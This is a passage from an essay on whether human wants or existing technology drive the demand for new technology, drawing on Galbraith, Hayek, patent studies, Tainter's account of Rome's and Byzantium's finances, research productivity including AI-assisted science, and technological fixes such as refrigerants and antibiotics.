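Winner later criticized this school of sociology for studying the groups whose opinions affected a design and neglecting people who had no say in it. By that argument, the bicycle example shows that wants influenced the design, but it leaves out people who lacked the money or standing to make a manufacturer listen.

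### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that production matters because it satisfies people's wants. He argued that a person's wants are urgent only if they originate with that person, and that production in a rich society increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. He concluded that we can't use those wants to show that the production is important.

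Galbraith describes two ways in which production creates wants. The passive way is emulation, as when one family buys a new car and the neighbours then want one. The active way is advertising and salesmanship, whose main function, he says, is to create new desires. A later edition of his book puts American spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though Galbraith accepts that not all of it went on creating wants. He contrasts the people whom advertisers can persuade with a hungry man, who never needs to be told that he wants food.

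Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and a taste for Jane Austen does not originate with the reader. By Galbraith's reasoning, literature would be worth very little, and teachers who gave their pupils a taste for poetry would be doing something suspect.

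Hayek's other objection is that Galbraith's wording suggests that producers determine what consumers want. In Hayek's view, each producer is only one influence among many. Rival firms try to persuade the same customer to buy different things, other consumers set an example, and the customer chooses between the offers.

Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still be important. A person who has learned to read may care about books more than about a second helping of dinner. His point about control is less complete. He allows that producers jointly influence wants, but he doesn't consider that their influence might lean in one direction. Competition between Ford and General Motors limits how far either can determine which car a family buys, but both firms advertise cars, and neither advertises alternatives such as living within walking distance of work. Their advertising may cancel out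 in the choice of brand and still strengthen the desire for cars in general.

Neither Galbraith nor Hayek measured the effect. The size of advertising budgets shows that firms expect advertising to pay, but it can pay by taking customers from a rival, without adding to what people want overall. The IEA's *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom*, a critique from a free-market think tank, objects that no scientific study has validated Galbraith's analysis.

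Both accept that most wants in a rich society would not exist if nobody made the goods. This agreement matters more than their disagreement for the question of where the demand for technology comes from. It means that, except for a few very basic wants, the case for human wants can't rest on what people wanted before the goods appeared. It has to rest on the argument that a learned want still belongs to the person who has it, and that this person can decline to buy.

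### Whose wants does flying open up?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (1998), in *Opportunities Before Efficiencies*, describes a chain of wants, each dependent on the one before. Once people could fly, they wanted to eat while flying, to fly to work by themselves, to fly faster than sound, to fly to the moon, and to watch television on the way. People with television then wanted to choose their own video. Kelly sees this as a loop in which technology creates demand and then supplies the means to meet it.

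All the wants in this list belong to passengers. Kelly doesn't mention the runways, fuel, radar and mechanics that the aircraft itself needs, so his example is closer to Galbraith's argument about consumers than to Arthur's list of what a car requires.

Most of the wants also contain an older, more general want. Nobody could want a meal on an aeroplane before there were aeroplanes, but people already got hungry on long journeys. Bored travellers wanted something to do well before there were seat-back screens, and storytellers imagined trips to the moon centuries before anyone flew. In each case flying made an existing want more specific by adding a new place where people had it and a new way for an airline to satisfy it. As with Arthur's cheaper lamps, technology created the demand only if one counts the specific want rather than the general one.

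The wish for a private video is harder to divide in this way. Without a shared screen showing everyone the same film, passengers would have had no reason to wish for a choice. A defender of Kelly should rely most on cases like this one, where the earlier solution produced the dissatisfaction. But the dissatisfaction is still human, and the airline installs individual screens because it hopes to sell tickets.

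One technology also doesn't always lead to the next. Very few people fly themselves to work, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. People can want such things for decades without being willing to pay what they cost.

Kelly supports his claim that technology is the "Prime Mover" of the economy with a calculation by the economist Robert Solow, which attributed about 80% of growth to technology. As Kelly explains, economists got such figures by adding up the contributions of labour, capital and other ordinary inputs, then assigning the remainder to technology. The remainder may show how much better people became at producing things, but not why anybody wanted those things.

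### Patents and the pull of demand

The economist Jacob Schmookler tried to measure the effect of demand on invention in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared American patents on capital goods, such as railway equipment, with investment by the industries that used those goods. Patents rose and fell with investment, generally after a delay, and industries that invested more also attracted more patents. Schmookler concluded that inventors concentrate on problems where the market is large.

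The delay between investment and the patents that followed is useful evidence, because if new inventions had simply driven investment, the patents should have come first. But a railway company buys locomotives to carry people and goods, so Schmookler's investment figures measure derived demand. They can't show whether railways expanded because people wanted to travel more or because an earlier invention had made them cheaper to run.

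David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg published a well-known critique of demand studies in 1979, aimed mainly at the later surveys of what had prompted successful innovations. These surveys usually credited demand. The two objected that researchers had confused demand with need. People have almost unlimited needs, so in hindsight anyone can find one that a successful product met. To show that demand *caused* an innovation, a researcher has to show that buyers had become willing to buy more at a given price.

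Suppose a firm sells 1,000 pumps a year at £50. It finds a cheaper way to make them, cuts the price to £30 and sells 2,000. Sales have doubled because the pumps became cheaper to make, but buyers may want them no more than before. If buyers had started buying 2,000 pumps a year at £50, demand would have risen. A survey that records only that the cheaper pump "met a market need" can't distinguish these cases. Some of the surveys also counted a manufacturer's own production problems as demand, which put Rosenberg's technical imbalances in the same category as consumers' wishes.

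Newer studies use patent citations, which record the earlier patents that an invention builds on. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr analysed 1.8 million American patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to work out how strongly each field drew on every other, and how long the influence took. They predicted each field's patents after 1995 from earlier patents in the fields it drew on. For example, if every 100 patents in field A had received 5 citations from field B seven years later, then 2,000 patents in field A in 1990 would add 100 to the prediction for field B in 1997.

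The predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting across 36 broad fields. Much of this could be because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field, the figure fell to 14%. They also checked whether growth in the fields that *use* an invention predicted patenting equally well, as we would expect if demand drove invention, and found that the fields supplying the earlier inventions mattered most. The results depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data.

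Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied nearly 10 million patents going back to 1836 and found that fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast themselves. The pattern disappeared when they reassigned the citation links at random. Including the links improved forecasts of patenting by an average of 20%, or 28% if the forecaster already knew how the neighbouring fields would grow.

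Pichler and colleagues' model shows how links between fields could affect the growth of knowledge. Suppose research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. With the model's illustrative settings and no links, knowledge also grows at 2% and 5%. If each field draws half its knowledge from the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%, so the slower field speeds up and the faster one slows down. But the model takes the growth of research effort as given, and any human demand for the results would have to act through that growth. If effort stopped growing in both fields, the long-run growth rates of knowledge would fall to zero however strong the links were.

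Other patent studies find strong connections between fields. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, found that the inventiveness of neighbouring fields and the structure of the links between them were equally important in the long run, though a burst of invention in a neighbouring field had the quicker effect. *Technology networks* (2018) identified a group of fields that reinforced one another through citations. At the start of the period these fields averaged about twice as many patent applications as the rest, and by 2011 about ten times as many.

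Consumer demand could be a common cause of some of these patterns. If millions of people want mobile phones, firms may patent better chips first and better screens a few years later. The screen patents might cite the chip patents even though the same consumers prompted both. The time lags and the comparison with user fields make this explanation less likely, but citations record only what an inventor built on, so they don't show who was expected to pay for the invention.

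Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, comes closer to a direct comparison by combining the patents of 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 with records of what they sold to one another. Industries went on to sell more and patent more when the industries whose patents they cited had produced more inventions. Growth in an industry's own sales, or in its customers' industries, did not lead to more patents.

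Hötte finds that the supply of earlier inventions matters, but finds no sign that demand from industrial customers does. This goes against Schmookler and is also a difficulty for Arthur. If existing technologies create most of the demand for new ones, much of that demand should reach inventors through industrial customers who need better parts and machines.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this. The data come in five-year steps, so they could miss a response that took only a year or two. Patents leave out many small improvements, and the results for links between industries change under a different statistical method. The sales figures also mix household and business purchases, so they can't separate final demand from derived demand.

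Earlier research doesn't settle the matter either. Hötte cites a 1995 study by Geroski and Walters, which found that rising output led to more innovation but not the reverse. In 1988, Adam Jaffe tried to separate the two influences on firms' productivity but could not do so with the data he had.

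## Tainter: solving problems makes societies more complex

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter is mainly concerned with the resources inventions require and how much they benefit a society, which patent counts don't measure. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) argues that societies respond to problems by adding specialists, rules, infrastructure and technology. Each addition takes resources to maintain, and after a certain point further additions bring less and less benefit. New problems keep arising, so people always want more solutions, but they may eventually lack the resources for them.

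### How returns fall

Tainter uses "complexity" to mean how many different parts and roles a society has, and how much organization coordinates them. This includes technology in the broad sense, and most of the ancient examples are soldiers, officials and laws rather than devices. People usually start with the solutions that take the least effort and resources, so later ones tend to take more for the same gain.

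American dairy farming is one example. Between 1850 and 1910 farmers began to milk through the winter, fed their cows better and followed stricter hygiene rules. Each cow gave about 50% more milk, but the work per cow rose from 77 hours a year to 141. As a result, an hour's work produced 25 pounds of milk instead of 31.

Growth in one part of a society also makes other parts grow. A state that digs irrigation canals needs officials to manage them, and the officials have to eat, so farmers must grow more food. The richer land then needs soldiers to guard it, who also have to eat. These needs resemble Arthur's supporting technologies, but Tainter also asks who pays for them.

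Suppose a farming valley takes on six projects, each of which costs 10 units of grain a year to keep up:

| Project | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit this project adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main canal | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Granary | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Road to market | 30 | 62 | 12 |
| Canal to poorer land | 40 | 68 | 6 |
| Canal inspectors | 50 | 68 | 0 |
| Office to supervise the inspectors | 60 | 62 | −6 |

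The valley does best if it stops after the road, when benefits exceed costs by 32. The second canal still adds some benefit, but less than it costs. After the sixth project, the valley gets the same total benefit as it did after the third, at twice the cost. On a graph with cost along the bottom and benefit up the side, the curve rises steeply, flattens and then turns down.

Tainter argues that societies become vulnerable once the curve starts to flatten, because they have little left over for emergencies and their members get so little for their taxes that some would be better off leaving. Collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of complexity, then becomes more likely with time, because a large enough emergency will eventually occur.

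The valley can't stop after the road, because new problems arise. If raiders start taking 15 units a year and a garrison costing 10 would stop them, the valley should pay for the garrison. But its surplus is then 22, down from 32 before the raids began.

The garrison's return depends on the comparison. It returns nothing compared with the year before the raids, but 15 units for the 10 spent compared with enduring them. Tainter generally makes the first comparison, so he counts spending that preserves existing conditions as a cost with no new benefit. A falling return may therefore mean that the world has become more dangerous rather than that complexity has become less effective.

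### Rome's finances

Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the king of Macedonia's treasury and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC. But a conqueror can seize a treasury only once, and must then govern and defend the province for centuries. Rome also conquered the richest targets first, and Britain, which Claudius invaded in AD 43, probably never covered its costs.

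Augustus largely ended the expansion. From then on the empire lived mainly on farm taxes, at rates that rarely changed, so emperors had little to spare for a war or a plague. In AD 64 Nero began to stretch the money by putting more base metal into the denarius, the main silver coin. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives its earlier silver content as 98%. Comparing the coin with soldiers' wages shows what later emperors gained from this policy:

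| Period | Silver in the denarius | Legionary's yearly pay | Equivalent in pure silver coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before Nero's change | 98% | 225 denarii | about 220 |
| Domitian (81–96) | 91% | 300 denarii | about 272 |
| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 58% | 400 denarii | about 233 |

Severus paid each soldier a third more coins than Domitian had, but about 14% less silver. The last column does not account for changes in the weight of the coin.

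By the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced the denarius was less than 5% silver. In the second century, a modius of wheat (about nine litres) normally cost half a denarius. Diocletian's price edict of 301 set the price at 100 denarii, and by 338 a modius sold in Egypt for more than 10,000. The government stopped accepting its own coins for taxes and collected supplies or bullion instead.

Between 235 and 284 the Roman empire suffered invasions, plague and civil wars, and had at least 27 recognized emperors. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by making the state much larger. The army grew from about 400,000 men to between 500,000 and 600,000, and Diocletian replaced the single imperial court with four. The government bound tenant farmers to the land and made many sons take up their fathers' occupations.

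Landowners owed about a third of their crop in tax and had to pay even on fields they left unplanted. By the 370s farmers had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces. Some people preferred the invaders. In 378, for example, miners in the Balkans went over to the Visigoths as a group. As the western government lost provinces, it had less money for soldiers, and so it lost more provinces. Its last emperor was deposed in 476.

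Some historians explain these events differently. Peter Heather argues in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that archaeological surveys show a prosperous countryside across much of the fourth-century empire, which is hard to reconcile with ruinous taxes. He mainly blames outside groups that had become larger and more united, partly under pressure from the Huns, and that seized the lands whose taxes paid for the army. Peter Brown and other historians of late antiquity object to the idea of a collapse and emphasize how much of Roman religion, law and culture continued under new rulers. *Growth and Decline* (Roman and Palmer, 2019) gives the state's decisions about army size and coinage a significant role in the empire's course.

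The eastern half of the empire is also a problem for Tainter's theory, because it had much the same institutions and survived. Tainter replies that the East was richer and easier to defend. The West had about a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. That is a good explanation, but it relies more on wealth and geography than on complexity.

Tainter acknowledges that the surviving records don't allow a quantitative test. The coins are strong evidence that the empire's costs exceeded its income, but they don't show that a simpler government would have fared better against the same invasions. Tainter agrees that Diocletian's larger state kept the empire going for a while.

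### Byzantium's simpler army

The surviving eastern empire, usually called the Byzantine Empire, later became less complex. A plague that began in 541 killed between a quarter and a third of its people, and in the seventh century Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616. The government halved it again around 659 and still couldn't afford to pay the army.

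According to Tainter, the government then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, so the army could support itself. It also merged provincial civil administration into the military. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. But defence became much cheaper, and soldiers fought better for their own farms. The empire nearly doubled in size after 840, and by the early eleventh century it again reached the Danube.

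Historians disagree about whether anyone planned this. Warren Treadgold accepts that there was a general grant of land to soldiers in the seventh century, whereas John Haldon argues that the link between land and military service developed gradually. If Haldon is right, the Byzantines still adapted successfully, but the case is weak evidence that a government can choose to simplify. The break-up of the Abbasid caliphate, Byzantium's main rival, in the ninth and tenth centuries also helped the recovery.

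Seventh-century Byzantium fits Tainter's definition of collapse because it rapidly lost an established level of complexity. Tainter still classes it as resilient because the state survived and recovered.

### What Tainter adds to Arthur and Ellul

All three writers expect solutions to lead to further needs. Arthur's cascades die out if each new technology leads to fewer than one more on average. Tainter suggests why that average might fall as a society grows more complex: the society spends more of its income maintaining what it already has. It may have many technical needs that nobody can afford to meet, and these are not opportunity niches in Arthur's sense.

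Byzantium looks like a counterexample to Ellul's law of irreversible progress, because the Byzantines lost much of their administration and schooling but remained the same civilization. Ellul could reply that his theory concerns the modern West.

Many of the problems Tainter describes, such as plagues, droughts and hostile neighbours, also originate outside technology, so they don't support the claim that technology creates most of the demand for more technology. Arms races are closer to that claim, since a new weapon in one state creates a problem for its rivals. Several European armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, with little lasting advantage to anyone. In Tainter's account, Europeans could sustain this competition only because they drew on the resources of other continents, and later on fossil fuels.

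Tainter comes closer to Ellul in a later article, *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (2011). He says that problems are inevitable and require increasing complexity, so conserving resources won't be enough. Byzantium fits this claim poorly too, because its government survived by becoming simpler.

The theory is also hard to test because a new source of energy can lift the whole curve. When wood ran short, the English turned reluctantly to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to mine and transport. But the flooded mines in Arthur's example led to the steam engine, and coal ended up making labour far more productive. Tainter says that returns will eventually fall again after such a change, but he gives no date, so no amount of growth could refute the prediction.

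### Are returns to research falling?

Invention could keep raising the returns on complexity, but Tainter argues that research has falling returns too. American industrial research staff increased 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, while corporate patents rose by only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s.

Tainter's medical example is weaker. The United States spent 3.3% of national income on health in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5% in 1982, when it was 74.5. Tainter divides years of life by the share of income spent and finds that the productivity of health spending fell by more than half. But people would live for decades without any doctors, so this ratio falls with almost any increase in spending, even if the spending is useful.

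Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation*, used later American patent records to ask whether innovation will remain as productive as it has been, and concluded that the usual optimism may be unwarranted. Patents per inventor, a common measure of this productivity, depends heavily on team size. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 between 1975 and 2000. If each inventor took part in as many patents a year as before, that increase alone would cut patents per inventor by 26%. But larger teams may produce better patents. Kim finds that the average productivity of both solo inventors and teams has fallen since 1976, while the upside potential of teams has increased.

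The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), measures research productivity without using patents, by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by a steady 35% a year, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the figures for American crops, whose yields grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them increased between 6 and 24 times. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the estimate that research productivity in the whole American economy halves every 13 years.

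These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. If chip density doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. Measured in transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. That measure overstates progress, because users don't value a chip in proportion to its transistors, but percentage growth isn't obviously the right measure either. Tainter's curve plots total benefit against total cost, and a falling percentage per researcher doesn't show where a society is on that curve.

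Economists express the idea with the equation

growth rate of ideas = δ × H / A^β

where H is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and δ is a constant. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a forum critique of Bloom and colleagues, gives a β of about 3 as the value needed to fit their data. Every doubling of A would then require eight times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate. But if the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, ideas could still grow by 1% a year. Harder ideas therefore need not bring stagnation, as the draft essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* also argues. The economist F. M. Scherer, whom Tainter cites, saw the catch. If research has to keep growing faster than the economy, everybody will eventually have to be a scientist.

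Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They linked American patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen. So had breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents in their wording but resemble later ones. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. Returns within a firm are still diminishing, since 10% more spending brings less than 10% more patents, but they have not worsened.

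Fort and colleagues also found that firms with more new patents still had faster growth in sales per worker. After about 2002, other factors held growth back. Asterisk suggests that the best firms now find it harder to take customers from weaker ones, perhaps because of regulation or the market power of established companies. If regulation is the main cause, this would fit Tainter's theory quite well, because rules are one form of complexity.

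Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and may patent more readily than they used to. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* suggests that more patenting may contribute to slower productivity growth. Fort and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the link between patents and growth has not weakened.

### AI and research productivity

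These studies use data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI could remove Scherer's limit, because research could grow without more people becoming scientists. That would not necessarily improve the return on research, and much of the early evidence is about the number of papers.

In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who began writing with language models posted about a third more papers on one large preprint server and over 50% more on two others. Polished prose also became a less reliable sign of quality. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern.

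In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied the use of AI in research across the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by about 5%. Citations are some evidence of useful work, though successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. Much of the data also predates language models.

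*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) seemed to offer direct evidence from industry, but in May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data. The paper had reported that an AI tool increased the number of new materials discovered at a large company by 44%.

The distinction between output and productivity is clearest where people can check a result. A correct proof of an old conjecture is a new idea whether a person or an AI found it, but an extra paper may contain no new ideas. Even for proofs, a full measure of productivity would have to account for the computing used and the time people spend checking the work. If AI doubles the number of submissions and journals respond by recruiting more reviewers and writing more rules, some of the gain will go to the kind of overhead Tainter describes.

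## Do technological fixes create the next problem?

A technological fix is a technical remedy for a problem, including one that earlier technology caused. Critics say fixes cause new problems that need further fixes, as in Ellul's example of the polluted river. This happens, but the chain can end if each new problem is smaller than the last.

### Weinberg's case for changing the device

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading a great many people to behave differently. Technical problems take far fewer decisions, so changing a device may be quicker than changing behaviour.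 For example, a woman has to remember the contraceptive pill every day, but needs to agree to an intra-uterine device only once. Similarly, safer cars protect drunk drivers and their passengers even if people continue to drive drunk.

Cars bear this out fairly well. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024, partly because cars became safer. But some safety devices worked only if people used them. American carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about 14% of people in the front seats wore them. The figure is now about 91%, largely because states required people to wear them. Weinberg accepted that technological fixes need social action like this and would never replace social engineering, but he hoped they would buy time.

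Weinberg also conceded much of the critics' charge, writing that fixes tend to "replace one social problem with another". His own essay contains an example. He thought the hydrogen bomb had made large wars less likely but left an unstable peace, so he proposed civil defence to stabilise it and nuclear desalination plants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended fixes on different grounds. In 1968 he argued, according to Newberry's summary in *Technological Fix*, that the choice is often between treating the symptoms of a social problem and not treating it at all. If so, it is unfair to compare a fix with a perfect cure that isn't available.

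### Moving a problem and shrinking it

Some fixes only move a problem. Power companies in Britain and the United States built tall chimneys, which gave nearby towns cleaner air but sent sulphur dioxide further afield, where it fell as acid rain. Scrubbers worked much better. They wash the gas out of the smoke with limestone and leave gypsum, which builders can use in plasterboard. Sulphur dioxide from American power plants has fallen by more than 90% since 1990, though a switch to gas and low-sulphur coal also helped.

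If a problem does 100 units of harm a year, and each fix leaves *r* times as much harm as before, including any new problem it causes, then the harm after *n* fixes is 100 × rⁿ. If r is 0.2, the harm falls to 20, then 4, then 0.8. If r is 1, as it roughly is for a tall chimney, the harm only changes place or form. If r is above 1, the harm grows with each fix.

The harm never reaches zero, so the chain ends when nobody thinks the remaining harm is worth fixing. If people ignore anything below 5 units, that takes two fixes when r is 0.2 and fourteen when r is 0.8.

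Harm can also grow between fixes, for example because more people buy the device. If it grows by a factor *g*, each round multiplies the harm by r × g, so the chain dies out only if r × g is below one. This condition is about the amount of harm, whereas Arthur's cascades depend on the number of technologies. A fix that replaced one large problem with three tiny ones could reduce the harm and still give inventors more problems to solve.

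### From poisonous gases to HFOs

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who had already developed leaded petrol, proposed using a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) instead. Two years later he inhaled some in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show that it was safe.

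CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight there would release their chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Carmakers replaced CFC-12 with HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine but is a strong greenhouse gas. Many have since switched to HFO-1234yf, a hydrofluoroolefin, which breaks down in the air within weeks.

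One of its breakdown products is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which lasts more or less indefinitely. The table shows what happens if a car's air conditioner leaks 700 grams of each refrigerant. Ozone depletion potential compares a gas with the same weight of CFC-11, and global warming potential compares it with carbon dioxide over 100 years.

| Refrigerant | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential | Warming from the leak, as carbon dioxide | TFA formed |
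| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonia (poisonous) | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| CFC-12 | 1 | 12,500 | 8,750 kg | None |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,530 | 1,070 kg | About 55–160 g |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 kg | About 700 g |

The warming potentials come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report. The last column assumes that 7% to 20% of the HFC and practically all of the HFO turn into TFA.

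For warming, r was about 0.12 when HFC-134a replaced CFC-12, and about 0.0003 at the next change. For TFA, r was somewhere between 4 and 13 at that next change. So nobody can say whether the total harm shrank without deciding how much TFA matters compared with warming.

That is harder to judge because the two chemicals build up differently over time. HFC-134a lasts about 14 years in the air, so a steady leak of one tonne a year would build up to about 14 tonnes and then stay level. If TFA were produced at the same rate, there would be 100 tonnes after a century and 200 after two. *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) links the increase in TFA to long-lived CFC replacements and anaesthetics, so not all of it comes from the newest refrigerants.

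Experts disagree about how much to worry about TFA. A scientific panel that advises the Montreal Protocol's members judged in 2024 that TFA poses minimal risk to people and aquatic life at current concentrations. Since June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency has rated it as harmful to reproduction, according to Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *Trifluoressigsäure, ein kleines Molekül als Endgegner*. Both could be right, because a hazard rating describes what a substance can do at some dose, while the panel considered the doses people and animals actually get. But those doses will rise if TFA keeps accumulating.

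Atwater (2026) reports in *The chemicals that keep us cool leave something behind* that TFA is also a challenge for drinking water treatment. Water companies may therefore need new equipment to deal with a problem that an earlier fix created. Carmakers could instead use carbon dioxide or propane, which don't form TFA. But carbon dioxide systems need much higher pressures and propane is flammable, so engineers would again have to contain a hazardous refrigerant, as they did in the 1920s, though with much better seals and sensors.

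### More air conditioners

Many home air conditioners used HCFC-22, which does some damage to ozone and has a global warming potential of 1,960. Manufacturers often replaced it with R-410A, a mixture that doesn't harm ozone but has a potential of about 2,260. For warming, r was therefore about 1.15, so the replacement made the problem slightly worse.

Growth in the number of machines matters more. In 2018 the International Energy Agency projected that the number of air conditioners would rise from 1.6 billion to 5.6 billion by 2050, which makes g about 3.5. If leaks rose in proportion and R-410A replaced HCFC-22, the warming from leaks would quadruple. With HFC-32, a common replacement with a global warming potential of 771, it would still rise by nearly 40%. To prevent an increase, manufacturers would need a refrigerant with a potential below 560, or machines that leak less.

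The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) similarly concludes that replacing refrigerants can't be the only approach when demand for cooling is growing so fast. It recommends reducing leaks, recovering old refrigerant and designing buildings that need less cooling. These are partly methods and rules, so they count as technology only in the broad sense. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but old machines will keep leaking for years.

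The ozone problem itself is shrinking. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, puts the largest Antarctic ozone shortfall of 2025 at 36.7 million tonnes, against a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the greater loss to weather and says long-term recovery is on track. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

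### Who wanted the substitutes?

People with working refrigerators had little reason to want a different gas. Suppose a substitute added £5 to the price of a refrigerator and prevented £50 of damage, spread across the world. The buyer would pay the £5 and receive almost none of the benefit. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would cost more and no law required anyone to buy them. It resumed the work in 1986, when regulation looked likely.

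The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs by half, and later amendments required them to stop. This created a large market for HFCs. The European Union then created a market for HFOs by banning refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 from new cars, a rule that covered every new car by 2017. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Protocol to HFCs worldwide. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

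In this case technology caused the harm, and governments turned the need for a repair into an opportunity niche. This only partly supports reading 2, because most of that demand would not have existed without the treaty. It also counts against reading 4, since governments redirected a whole industry.

The treaty was large-scale social engineering, but it had the advantage Weinberg saw in devices. Governments had to change the conduct of only a fairly small number of chemical and equipment makers, and billions of people could go on using refrigerators as before. Enforcement is still imperfect. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe in the air. They also agreed on a $695 million fund for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply.

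Law can also limit the choice of fixes, because a company won't build a factory for a refrigerant that may be illegal in five years. At a July 2026 meeting, a member of the treaty's technical panel said that regulatory decisions, and delays in making them, could affect which substitutes are available, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record.

### Bacteria and weeds that adapt

Refrigerants cause new problems by accident, and the ozone layer doesn't adapt to them. Antibiotics have a more persistent problem because they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so using a drug makes it gradually less useful. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that penicillin resistance among the staphylococci she tested at a London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Doctors began using methicillin against penicillin-resistant strains in 1959, and British researchers reported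 resistance to it in 1961.

In the earlier formula, a new antibiotic may have a very low r, but g is large because resistant bacteria spread. If a drug cuts deaths from an infection to a tenth and resistance then raises them tenfold, deaths return to their original level and people need another drug.

Before penicillin, 82% of 122 patients at Boston City Hospital with *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood died. Antibiotics and better care generally have since reduced the death rate for such patients to about a quarter. Successive drugs have kept the harm well below its original level, but the need for new drugs shows no sign of ending.

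The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the drug and bacterium combinations it monitors. Resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million, according to an estimate published in *The Lancet* in 2024.

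The need for new antibiotics is urgent, but it is a poor opportunity niche. Doctors sensibly reserve a new antibiotic for the worst infections, so its maker sells very little. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. England's health service now pays makers of some antibiotics a fixed annual fee however much of them it uses, which is another case of public policy creating demand for a fix.

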